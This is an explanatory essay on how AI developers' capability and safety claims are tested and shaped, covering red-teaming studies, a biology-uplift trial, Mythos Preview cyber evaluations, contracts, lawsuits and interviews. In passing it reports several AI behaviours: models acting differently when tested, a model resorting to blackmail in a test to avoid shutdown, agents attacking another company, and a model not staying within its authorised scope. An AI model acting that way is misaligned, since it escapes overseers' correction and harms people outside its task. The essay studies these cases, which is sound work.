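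The wording of red-teaming instructions can change the result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and identified thirteen ways in which the instructions varied, such as their length and how precisely they named a risk. They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks with an AI model as the red-teamer, varying the instructions but not the attacker or its method. The wording helped predict how often the attacks succeeded. Human testers may react less strongly to wording than a model does, but a developer that publishes a success rate without the instructions has left out part of the method.

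Graders can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Suppose a model tells a tester that doubling the dose of a common painkiller is safe. One grader calls this dangerous, and another points out that the tester had claimed to be a nurse. In Anthropic's early red-teaming project, the crowdworkers who attacked the model also judged its answers. In their 2024 study, Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by the type of harm they examined. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms on which people may disagree, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that hardly anyone would defend, such as leaking private information. The reported success rate of attacks meant to elicit hate speech depends heavily on whose standards the graders apply.

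Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who create or reuse sets of prompts for red-teaming. The practitioners' disciplines influenced whether they saw the work as open exploration or as classifying answers. The researchers argue that harmfulness is "constructed through choices about prompts, categories, evaluation metrics, and collaborations". This seems right about how many harmful answers a team reports and how it ranks them, but less convincing about M's advice on the painkiller, which could injure somebody however the team categorised it.

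The developer can then retrain M or add a filter. If the red-teamers repeat their attempts and fail, the system card may report that the problem is fixed, though M might still give the same advice when someone asks differently. Feffer's team often couldn't tell whether the developers in the six exercises had dealt with the problems adequately. All six exercises turned up harmful or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The team suggests that employees may never recommend such a drastic step because of their conflicting interests, and that outsiders who would recommend it lack the power to insist. But the six cases came from public reports and news stories. A company that cancels a model has little reason to publish its red-team results, so exercises that stopped a release could easily be missing from the sample.

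Only some of the findings reach the public. Three of the six exercises came with examples of harmful output, and only one came with its full set of 38,961 attacks. Developers have a good reason to withhold details that might help an attacker. The 2024 study therefore recommends that reports at least name the important risks that the team knew it hadn't tested. Outside assessors can't always fill the gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that when assessors use confidential information, the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

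### When red-teamers find nothing

A red team that finds nothing has only weak evidence that M is safe. By the same calculation as for Anthropic's 16 survey answers, a thousand independent attempts without a dangerous answer are compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 dangerous answers in a million similar conversations. No number of attempts puts an upper limit on the rate for questions that nobody on the team thought of.

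Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently in ordinary use.

The developer could estimate how many flaws its testers miss by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws. That puts the total at about 60, of which the two teams together have found 50. This estimate of the total is too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which inflates the overlap.

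The critique *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current efforts focus too narrowly on technical flaws in the models. For example, M might handle every question about painkillers correctly, while a pharmacy's app feeds it an outdated leaflet. Microsoft's red team does test whole products, and describes its experience in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), but it admits that many questions about how to run such tests are still open. Red-teaming is still worth doing, because in all six exercises in the 2024 study it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seem to have missed.

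### 153 novices in a laboratory

Red-teamers can show that a model will give out dangerous information, but not that anyone could use it. Accurate instructions may be of little use to someone who has never handled living cells. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

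From June to August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no technical instruction. The assessors didn't know which participants had used AI.

The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead.

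The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After seeing how few had finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. Other results point the same way. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and in cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing, it succeeded about six days sooner.

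### Two claims from one trial

The fairest short summary of this trial is probably that the models helped a little with individual tasks, that a very large effect on a typical task is unlikely, and that the effect on the whole sequence is unknown. But people can quote the paper correctly and still mislead. A developer that wants to reassure a regulator can cite it as showing that AI gave novices no significant uplift, even though the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. A campaigner for stricter safeguards can cite the estimate that AI makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed, leaving out that it came from an unplanned analysis and that its interval includes a 26% reduction in success.

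Both claims also need a date. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, reached participants only on days 28 and 35. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the same month Anthropic was deciding about Opus 4.6. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. A developer therefore couldn't use this trial to rule out uplift from a 2026 model.

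More skilled users might also have got more out of the same models. Some 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to find it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The missile engineers MacKenzie studied also had more doubts about their technology than people who didn't work on it directly.

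The trial was unusually careful, but its results still depended on judgement. After the sessions ended, the researchers cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original target, because participants had received less material than that target assumed. They did this before learning who had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the change to favour one group. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but it had no authority over the design.

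Developers also run their own uplift trials. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported one in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by people with only the internet scored 25% on average, and plans by people who could also use Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. This is consistent with the laboratory trial, because models are good at producing text, and a well-written plan can still fail if the person carrying it out lacks the manual skill. Hong and colleagues note that the few public trials of hands-on work before theirs, including one by Anthropic, were very small, short or both.

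Uplift expressed as a ratio also depends on how hard the task is. The control group scored 25%, so no model could have raised the score more than fourfold. If the control group had scored 50%, even perfect plans would only have doubled the score. A company that sets its threshold as a multiple can therefore make the threshold easier or harder to reach by choosing a different task.

### Claude Mythos Preview

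On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that it considered too dangerous for general release. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by its security researchers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that Anthropic had been most worried in its internal tests by the model's ability to combine the flaws it found into complete attacks. Anthropic's own testing led it to restrict the release, unlike in the six exercises from the 2024 study.

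*Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision’* (Small, 2026) reported that critics were calling the warning a marketing ploy. The forum post *Against credulous AI hype* argued that release documents are mainly advertising for customers and investors, though it conceded that not everything in them is false. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the writer Cal Newport went further and suggested discounting AI companies' own claims almost entirely.

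A company that says its model is too dangerous to sell is also advertising the model's power, whether or not the claim is true. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made more useful objections, because evidence could answer them. According to AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she pointed out that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing security tools and no rate of false alarms, and that the restricted release kept independent experts from checking the claims. The flyingpenguin blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the "thousands" of flaws appeared in the launch announcements but nowhere in the 244-page system card. If that is right, the widely repeated figure was missing from the document where readers would look for evidence.

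One outside body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), did have access to the model and published its own tests within a week of the announcement. In one test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

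AISI's test confirmed that the model could carry out a long attack by itself on a small, weakly defended network once someone had given it access. It didn't confirm the thousands of flaws in real software, because AISI hadn't examined them. It also didn't show how the model would do against a well-protected company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms.

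Readers took opposite claims from the same test. Willison (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that it supported Anthropic's claims that the model is exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks. Willison was partly right, since the model did have to find weaknesses in the simulated network, but AISI had put them there. Help Net Security presented an untested question as a negative result. AISI had written only that it couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

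In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Two equally good versions that each succeed about half the time would differ by three or more successes in roughly a quarter of such ten-attempt comparisons. But the newer version also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, so it probably was better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10.

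Part of the public disagreement arose because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. Some sceptics argued that the model was no better than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released without catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that this was nearly true of the early version, but not of the stronger one that Anthropic's partners received. Epoch combined about fifteen security benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model turns a known flaw into an attack. On this combined measure, the stronger version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range from 3 to 13 months.

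Epoch found much weaker evidence that the model was a large advance in finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, received reports of one minor vulnerability and four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had.

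Anthropic's claim about building attacks has therefore held up well, but its claim about finding flaws is still partly open. Somebody could settle the second claim by giving an older model the same software, budget and number of people to check its reports, and counting how many of the flaws it finds.

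## What contracts, court files and insiders show about commercial incentives

The critics who called Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview a marketing ploy thought that money shaped what the company said. Developers can gain from exaggerating what a model can do, but also from understating it. Sales, funding and share offerings give them a reason to claim that a model is highly capable. Capability thresholds, regulation and liability can give them a reason to claim that it lacks dangerous capabilities, because such a finding spares the company extra safeguards and delays. If money shapes what companies tell people, the same company should tend to overstate a model's capabilities to customers and understate them when it decides about safeguards.

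Developers sometimes claim in one sentence that a model is both capable and aligned, meaning that it does what people want. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the smartest and best-aligned model in the world.

### What would count as evidence

Showing that a developer has a financial motive to adjust its claims proves very little, because every developer has one. Evidence supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false, and companies that don't adjust their claims for money have this motive too.

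Stronger evidence of commercial influence would be two drafts of the same claim, with no new test result between them and a record of who asked for the change and why. An internal figure that contradicts the published one would also be stronger evidence, if the people who published the claim knew about the contradiction. Without such records, researchers can look for a time when the incentive changed but the model didn't, or compare companies that had the same incentive and behaved differently.

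Bias can also arise without leaving any of these traces. Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarking does harm through practices that are each defensible and involve no explicit wrongdoing. For example, a company might hire people who believe in its product and check disappointing scores more carefully than pleasing ones. This could bias its results without anyone altering a claim or leaving a written record of the bias.

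### What investors respond to

In February 2023, Google advertised its chatbot Bard with an answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Grill notes that Google lost about $100 billion in market value in a single day. Economists estimate the effect of such news by subtracting the return that a share would probably have had anyway:

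abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual daily drift, and b is how strongly the share moves with the market. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7.7% that day, and the Nasdaq index fell about 1.7%. If b is 1 and a is close to zero, the abnormal return was about −6%. For a share whose daily return normally differs from the market's by about 2 percentage points, a fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

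The calculation can't show which piece of news caused the fall. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, and on the day itself Google gave a presentation in Paris with little new in it. Even if the error accounted for the whole $100 billion, the episode would only show that investors punish a visible failure. To show that money changed a claim, one would need to know what Google did differently afterwards. Ten months later, as Grill also notes, critics complained that Google's videos of its Gemini model were misleading about how fast it responded.

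Investors use benchmark scores. PitchBook (2026), an investment research company, gave Anthropic a score of 9.0 for the durability of its competitive advantage, citing Claude Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro (69.2% against 58.6%), which it called the benchmark most correlated with real programming. OpenAI later found that many of the benchmark's tasks were broken. In Cursor's stricter harness, Opus 4.8's score fell by more than its lead over GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.5's score might have fallen there too. But PitchBook had also written that Anthropic's advantage "is not the benchmark", and had pointed to Claude Code, the company's programming product, which brings in $2.5 billion a year and is hard for customers to replace. The benchmark's flaws would therefore have mattered little to an investor who read the whole paragraph.

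### A capability claim in a contract

For several years, a capability claim could have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its rights under their agreement stopped at artificial general intelligence. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) gives the definition as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built such a system.

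No benchmark measures "most economically valuable work", and the party deciding whether OpenAI had reached AGI stood to gain from the decision. OpenAI and Microsoft apparently recognised this difficulty, and in December 2024 The Information reported that they had agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have reached AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Accountants can check profit, but it reflects how well a product sells as much as what the model can do.

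In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would now keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI. But OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, so it still had a large financial incentive to have AGI confirmed.

Six months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the clause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032 however far the technology advances, and OpenAI pays its revenue share until 2030, up to a cap. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Irish Times that it had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty". The clause had worried Microsoft even though OpenAI never invoked it, and nobody found out how a panel would have judged a declaration.

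The clause was removed in April 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that on 3 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

This is close to a natural experiment for the money theory, and the result doesn't match the theory's simple version. OpenAI didn't make a declaration when doing so could have freed it from obligations to Microsoft. Its president made the claim only when it no longer had any effect on the contract. Other factors could also explain the timing. A formal declaration would have started a fight with OpenAI's largest shareholder and main supplier of computing power, and the panel might have rejected it. An informal one was free publicity for a company preparing to sell shares. Astra was also better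 than any model OpenAI had released before April, so the incentive wasn't the only thing that had changed.

### Who pays for the tests

OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and companies increasingly write the tests on which they compete. Scale AI makes SWE-Bench Pro and helped to organise Humanity's Last Exam. It also sells training data to developers, and a famous expert-written exam is a good advertisement for that business. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI work.

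That looks bad, but the exam came out five months before the deal. Anyone who suspects favouritism could check whether Meta's models do better on the exam than their results on other tests would predict.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe a less sinister problem. Customers, regulators and rival companies all benefit from a valid benchmark, but its maker can charge for only part of that benefit. The maker will therefore keep investing until

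α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

where I is the investment, B is the benchmark's validity, V is the value of that validity to everyone, C is the cost, and α is the share of the value that the maker can collect. For society as a whole, α would be 1. Suppose that an investment of I million dollars creates a value of 20√I million. Society would do best with an investment of $100 million. A maker who collects 30% of the value would stop at $9 million.

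This would explain why reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question, even if nobody wanted a bad exam. It explains less about tests that developers pay for, because in Esposito and Zhang's model more investment reduces only the random error in a score, while critics of developers' funding mostly worry about systematic bias. In addition, the paper's evidence on how scarce expert question writers are comes from micro1, a company that supplies such experts.

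Developers have similar power over outside evaluations. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it. Invited evaluators depend on the company's goodwill, while those it pays have a conflict of interest. Much also depends on the terms of a review. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed METR's review of the Opus 4.6 decision. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to embed evaluators with employee-like access, and Kalkar and colleagues report that there was already tension over what these evaluators may publish. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would presumably get more work if the law required evaluations,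 but this interest doesn't change the facts about access.

Companies can also test each other's models. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the two companies dropped a deal to do this after it had reached the contract stage, and concludes that they were caught in a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. One failed negotiation can't establish that, and the two companies had published tests of each other's models in August 2025, so at least one voluntary agreement worked.

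### What insiders have described

Employees know which results a company left out, but some have stood to lose money if they criticised it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back such shares, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. The terms show that the company could have suppressed criticism, but not that it suppressed any particular finding about a model.

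In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish and had begun holding back some strategically important papers for six months. One employee told the newspaper that the company had stopped a study in which Google's Gemini did worse than rival models, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. If that is accurate, commercial concerns kept a capability claim from the public. But the same employee said the company had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, because it would have looked like retaliation. If DeepMind had only wanted to make its rivals look bad, it would have published that paper. DeepMind replied that its policies preserve its teams' ability to publish.

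The best example of two drafts is older and concerns a different kind of AI, the recommendation systems that choose what people see online. In December 2020 Reuters reported that a senior manager at Google had told researchers writing a study of these systems to take care to strike a positive tone. An earlier draft seen by Reuters raised concerns about disinformation and unfair results, while the published version said the systems can promote accurate information and fairness. The instruction and the changed text together are nearly all the evidence one could want. However, the manager had added that this didn't mean hiding the real challenges, and nothing in the report connects the instruction to a particular sum of money.

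Commercial plans can also affect claims through time pressure. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into about a week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful. Even if everybody is honest, a short test tends to favour ruling out a capability because it leaves less time to elicit it.

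Some employees have left AI companies over what the companies were willing to study. Wired reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, had told colleagues as he left that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that a company that puts AI into the world should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. Cunningham's complaint was about research on AI's economic effects. The plainest insider statement about benchmark scores is still Yann LeCun's that the Llama 4 results were fudged, though he didn't say who had decided to do it or why.

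### What the law punishes

In February 2024 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, asked a California court to declare that GPT-4 was already AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence. He relied partly on a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers called the model an early and incomplete version of AGI. Grill mentions that other scholars had criticised the paper because outsiders didn't have the data to check it. Kwon told OpenAI's staff that GPT-4 was not AGI, because people still did vastly more of the economy's work than the model did.

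Unusually, OpenAI had a financial reason to insist that its best model wasn't very capable. It was also right, on any ordinary reading of the definition. Musk withdrew the case in June 2024, before a judge had ruled on the question, and later sued in a federal court. The private notes and messages made public in the federal case concern the control of OpenAI and its change into a profit-making business much more than test results.

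Courts and regulators have had more success with "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI or what its AI can do. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found 53%. Also that year, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with deceiving investors. They allege that he raised more than $40 million for an app that supposedly bought things automatically, when its automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines did the work, and that he restricted access to the internal automation figures.

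If prosecutors prove the charge against Saniger, it will meet the standard for showing that money shaped a claim, because it includes an internal number, a public statement that contradicted it and the funds raised on that statement. But neither company trained a leading AI model, and the claims were easy to check because either a program placed the order or a person did. A claim to have "the world's most intelligent model" would be much harder to disprove in court.

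California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the other incentive. It forbids developers of the largest models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that hides a known result would break the law, but one that wrongly rules out a risk because of a weak test might not, provided it believed the test.

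A fine of $1 million is small for companies of this size, so publicity may matter more to them. The law gives developers a reason to be careful about claiming a model is safe, but it doesn't apply to ordinary boasts about programming or mathematics, which fall under consumer and securities law.

New laws may produce better records. Kalkar and colleagues list a July 2026 Illinois law that requires large developers to have their catastrophic-risk assessments independently audited every year from 2028. California's SB 813, which passed in September, sets up official recognition for evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them. In late September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can force companies to hand over documents in such an inquiry, but the public may never see them, and an investigation is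 not a finding of wrongdoing.

### What Anthropic told investors

Share offerings are thought to give companies the clearest incentive to exaggerate. Anthropic sent a confidential draft of its registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, on 1 June 2026 and announced this the same day (Anthropic, 2026). It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) publicly on 26 October. The cover carries a standard notice that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

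Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's S-1, or 28%. In the filing of SpaceX, which also develops AI models, they took up 38 of more than 250, or at most 15%. Anthropic warned that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company described its release decisions as judgement calls and said it couldn't guarantee that it would correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict, which is a franker account of how rule-outs work than most system cards give.

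Securities law explains much of this. Investors who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement misstates or omits a fact that matters to the investment, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A warning printed in advance is a good defence, so here a company has a legal incentive to admit danger, which is the opposite of what the theory predicted. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list many risks.

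The warnings are also carefully worded. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic warned that future models could behave in ways resembling blackmail to avoid being shut down, and stated that it wasn't alleging this of Claude today. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the company had reported that the model resorted to blackmail in a fictional test scenario. Both statements can be true, because a staged test isn't ordinary use and later models may behave better. But "could" can refer to behaviour that has never happened or to behaviour already seen in a test, and someone who reads only the warning can't tell which is meant. In 2021 a federal appeals court held, in a case against Alphabet, that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has materialised.

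Other critics asked who the warnings were for. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus for the public. That is a fair request, but the existing form only requires companies to disclose risks to the investment. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company, and notes that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

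Zvi also describes automating AI research as the core of the business plan, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Both incentives apply to this one capability. In its risk reports, Anthropic has to decide whether its models are close to automating its research, and a "yes" brings extra duties. In the prospectus, it tells investors that its future depends on automating that research. The two positions are consistent as long as the company is below the threshold but moving towards it. One way to look for the effect of money on a capability claim is to compare how Anthropic describes this ability to the two audiences over the next year, preferably in documents from the same month.

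### When companies spoke against their interests

OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, which it had promoted, and SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended, although its own models had high scores on both. When it released Astra, it said the model was more likely than its predecessor to stay within what it was authorised to do. It also reported, though it could have left this out, that Astra's written reasoning had become a less reliable way to monitor the model.

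The more commercially costly admissions came in August, when both OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to offer shares. In one, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing as a result. It had also stopped some training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. Meanwhile, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. By the end of the month, Anthropic had also announced a pause in some of its riskier training.

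Two companies in the same financial position thus made opposite statements within days of each other. The difference is probably due to the serious accident OpenAI had just had, since a motive the companies shared can't explain it.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had planned a public release in October. Commercial incentives alone would have favoured releasing the model with a reassuring paragraph in the system card, since OpenAI already had the product and a date, and its rivals had new models out.

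The delay may still fit the theory that money decides, because another accident may have cost OpenAI more than waiting, especially with regulators watching. But if both a release and a delay count as evidence for the theory, it no longer predicts anything. A testable version would have to specify beforehand how bad a test result must be before a company gives up the revenue. Researchers would also need to see the results for models that companies did release, and outsiders haven't seen even the results for GPT-6.1 Astra. The statement that its tests went badly is itself a capability claim, and it reached the public through a newspaper.

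### How leaks and lawsuits select the evidence

Records that come out through leaks or lawsuits are valuable because their authors usually weren't writing for the public. But they are an unrepresentative sample. The people who chose them had a grievance, a moral concern or a legal case, and had no reason to pass on routine messages in which colleagues checked a number and found it correct.

A large enough archive of company messages will contain embarrassing lines whatever the company did. If one message in 10,000 sounds damning when read alone, 200,000 messages from an honest company will include about 20. A lawyer who searches for words such as "hide" or "fudge" will find most of them. Judging whether 20 is a lot would require the same search at another company, and courts don't order searches just for comparison.

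Lawsuits also produce documents about the matter in dispute. Musk's lawyers wanted evidence of broken promises about a charity, so they had little reason to ask how an evaluation team chose its harness. A settlement can end the search before anyone gets to the relevant files. Companies also learn from such cases, and staff who expect a judge to read their messages will settle delicate questions by telephone or copy in a lawyer, hoping to keep the exchange confidential. A company that is careless about what it puts in writing will then look worse than a careful one that made the same decisions.

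The people who speak out are also an unrepresentative sample. Kokotajlo was willing to lose most of his family's wealth, and LeCun was leaving to start a company. Colleagues who thought the numbers were fair, or who couldn't risk objecting, have mostly not been heard. A regulator with the power to demand documents could get a better sample by choosing a few system cards at random and asking for every draft of each and the test results its writers had at the time.

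## What interviews and fieldwork have found, and how such studies can be done

Leaks and lawsuits reveal the records that somebody wanted to use. Researchers who interview people or watch them at work can choose their own questions and ask about routine decisions that nobody would bother to leak. So far they have mostly studied people who use benchmarks or build products on other companies' models. No published study seems to have followed a capability claim through a company that trains leading models.

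### What people say about benchmark scores

In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States about whether benchmarks inform their decisions (*More than Marketing?*, 2024). Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The interviewees included doctoral students, a nurse and a venture capitalist. The paper lists their roles but not their employers, so readers can't tell whether any worked for a developer of leading models.

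All 19 interviewees used benchmarks to compare models. But in product and policy work, few relied on scores for important decisions, and bad scores influenced them more than good ones. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against it, because of a benchmark. People in research took scores more seriously, and one team leader said an academic paper won't get published if it doesn't beat the benchmark.

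A scientist who worked on products described late nights after disappointing results, when the team would try to "slip in another checkpoint", meaning a different snapshot of the model, before the release. This may well give customers a better model. But if teams search less carefully for mistakes when scores are high, the mistakes that remain in published scores will tend to make models look better than they are.

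Interviews with nineteen people, recruited partly through other participants and social media, can show that something happens but not how often. The interviews are also old enough that one participant named MMLU, a multiple-choice test, as one of the major benchmarks then in use.

For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed another 19 people between February and May 2025, including designers, software engineers and two marketing specialists. Most of them built products on models that other companies had trained, so this isn't evidence about frontier developers either. The interviewees could collect test results but often didn't know what to fix, because a bad answer might come from their prompt, the documents their system had looked up, or the model. Many relied on "vibe checks", trying out a system and judging it by feel. The researchers defend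 this as a necessary adaptation to software that can answer the same question differently each time.

The same difficulty may make developers' claims harder to challenge. A customer who finds M much worse at programming than they expected from its 62% score has to consider that their own prompts may be at fault, and will rarely be in a position to tell the developer that the claim was wrong.

The interview study that came closest to a large developer took place at Microsoft. Van der Maden and colleagues report that other researchers conducted 26 interviews there and received 332 survey responses. Teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, and 46.5% reported choosing their metrics ad hoc. But these teams were adding language models to software products, so their habits may differ a good deal from those of the people who prepare a system card.

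### What people leave out

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years in American AI laboratories in the late 1980s and early 1990s, studying engineers who built expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. When she asked about their work, they described designing and writing programs. She also saw them spend much of their time attending meetings, handling messages and keeping the computers running, which they didn't count as real work. They weren't frontier developers in the present sense, and their technology was very different from today's, but her observation is still a warning to anyone who relies on interviews. An engineer who explains how M got its score may describe the harness carefully but forget to mention the meeting at which somebody asked for one more run.

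*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) is also an ethnography, a study in which a researcher joins a group and records what its members do. For 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, Szymanski worked with a team of three people at an American university who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. She observed 70.8 hours of work, read the team's messages and draft marking schemes, and interviewed the developers and the teaching experts who helped them.

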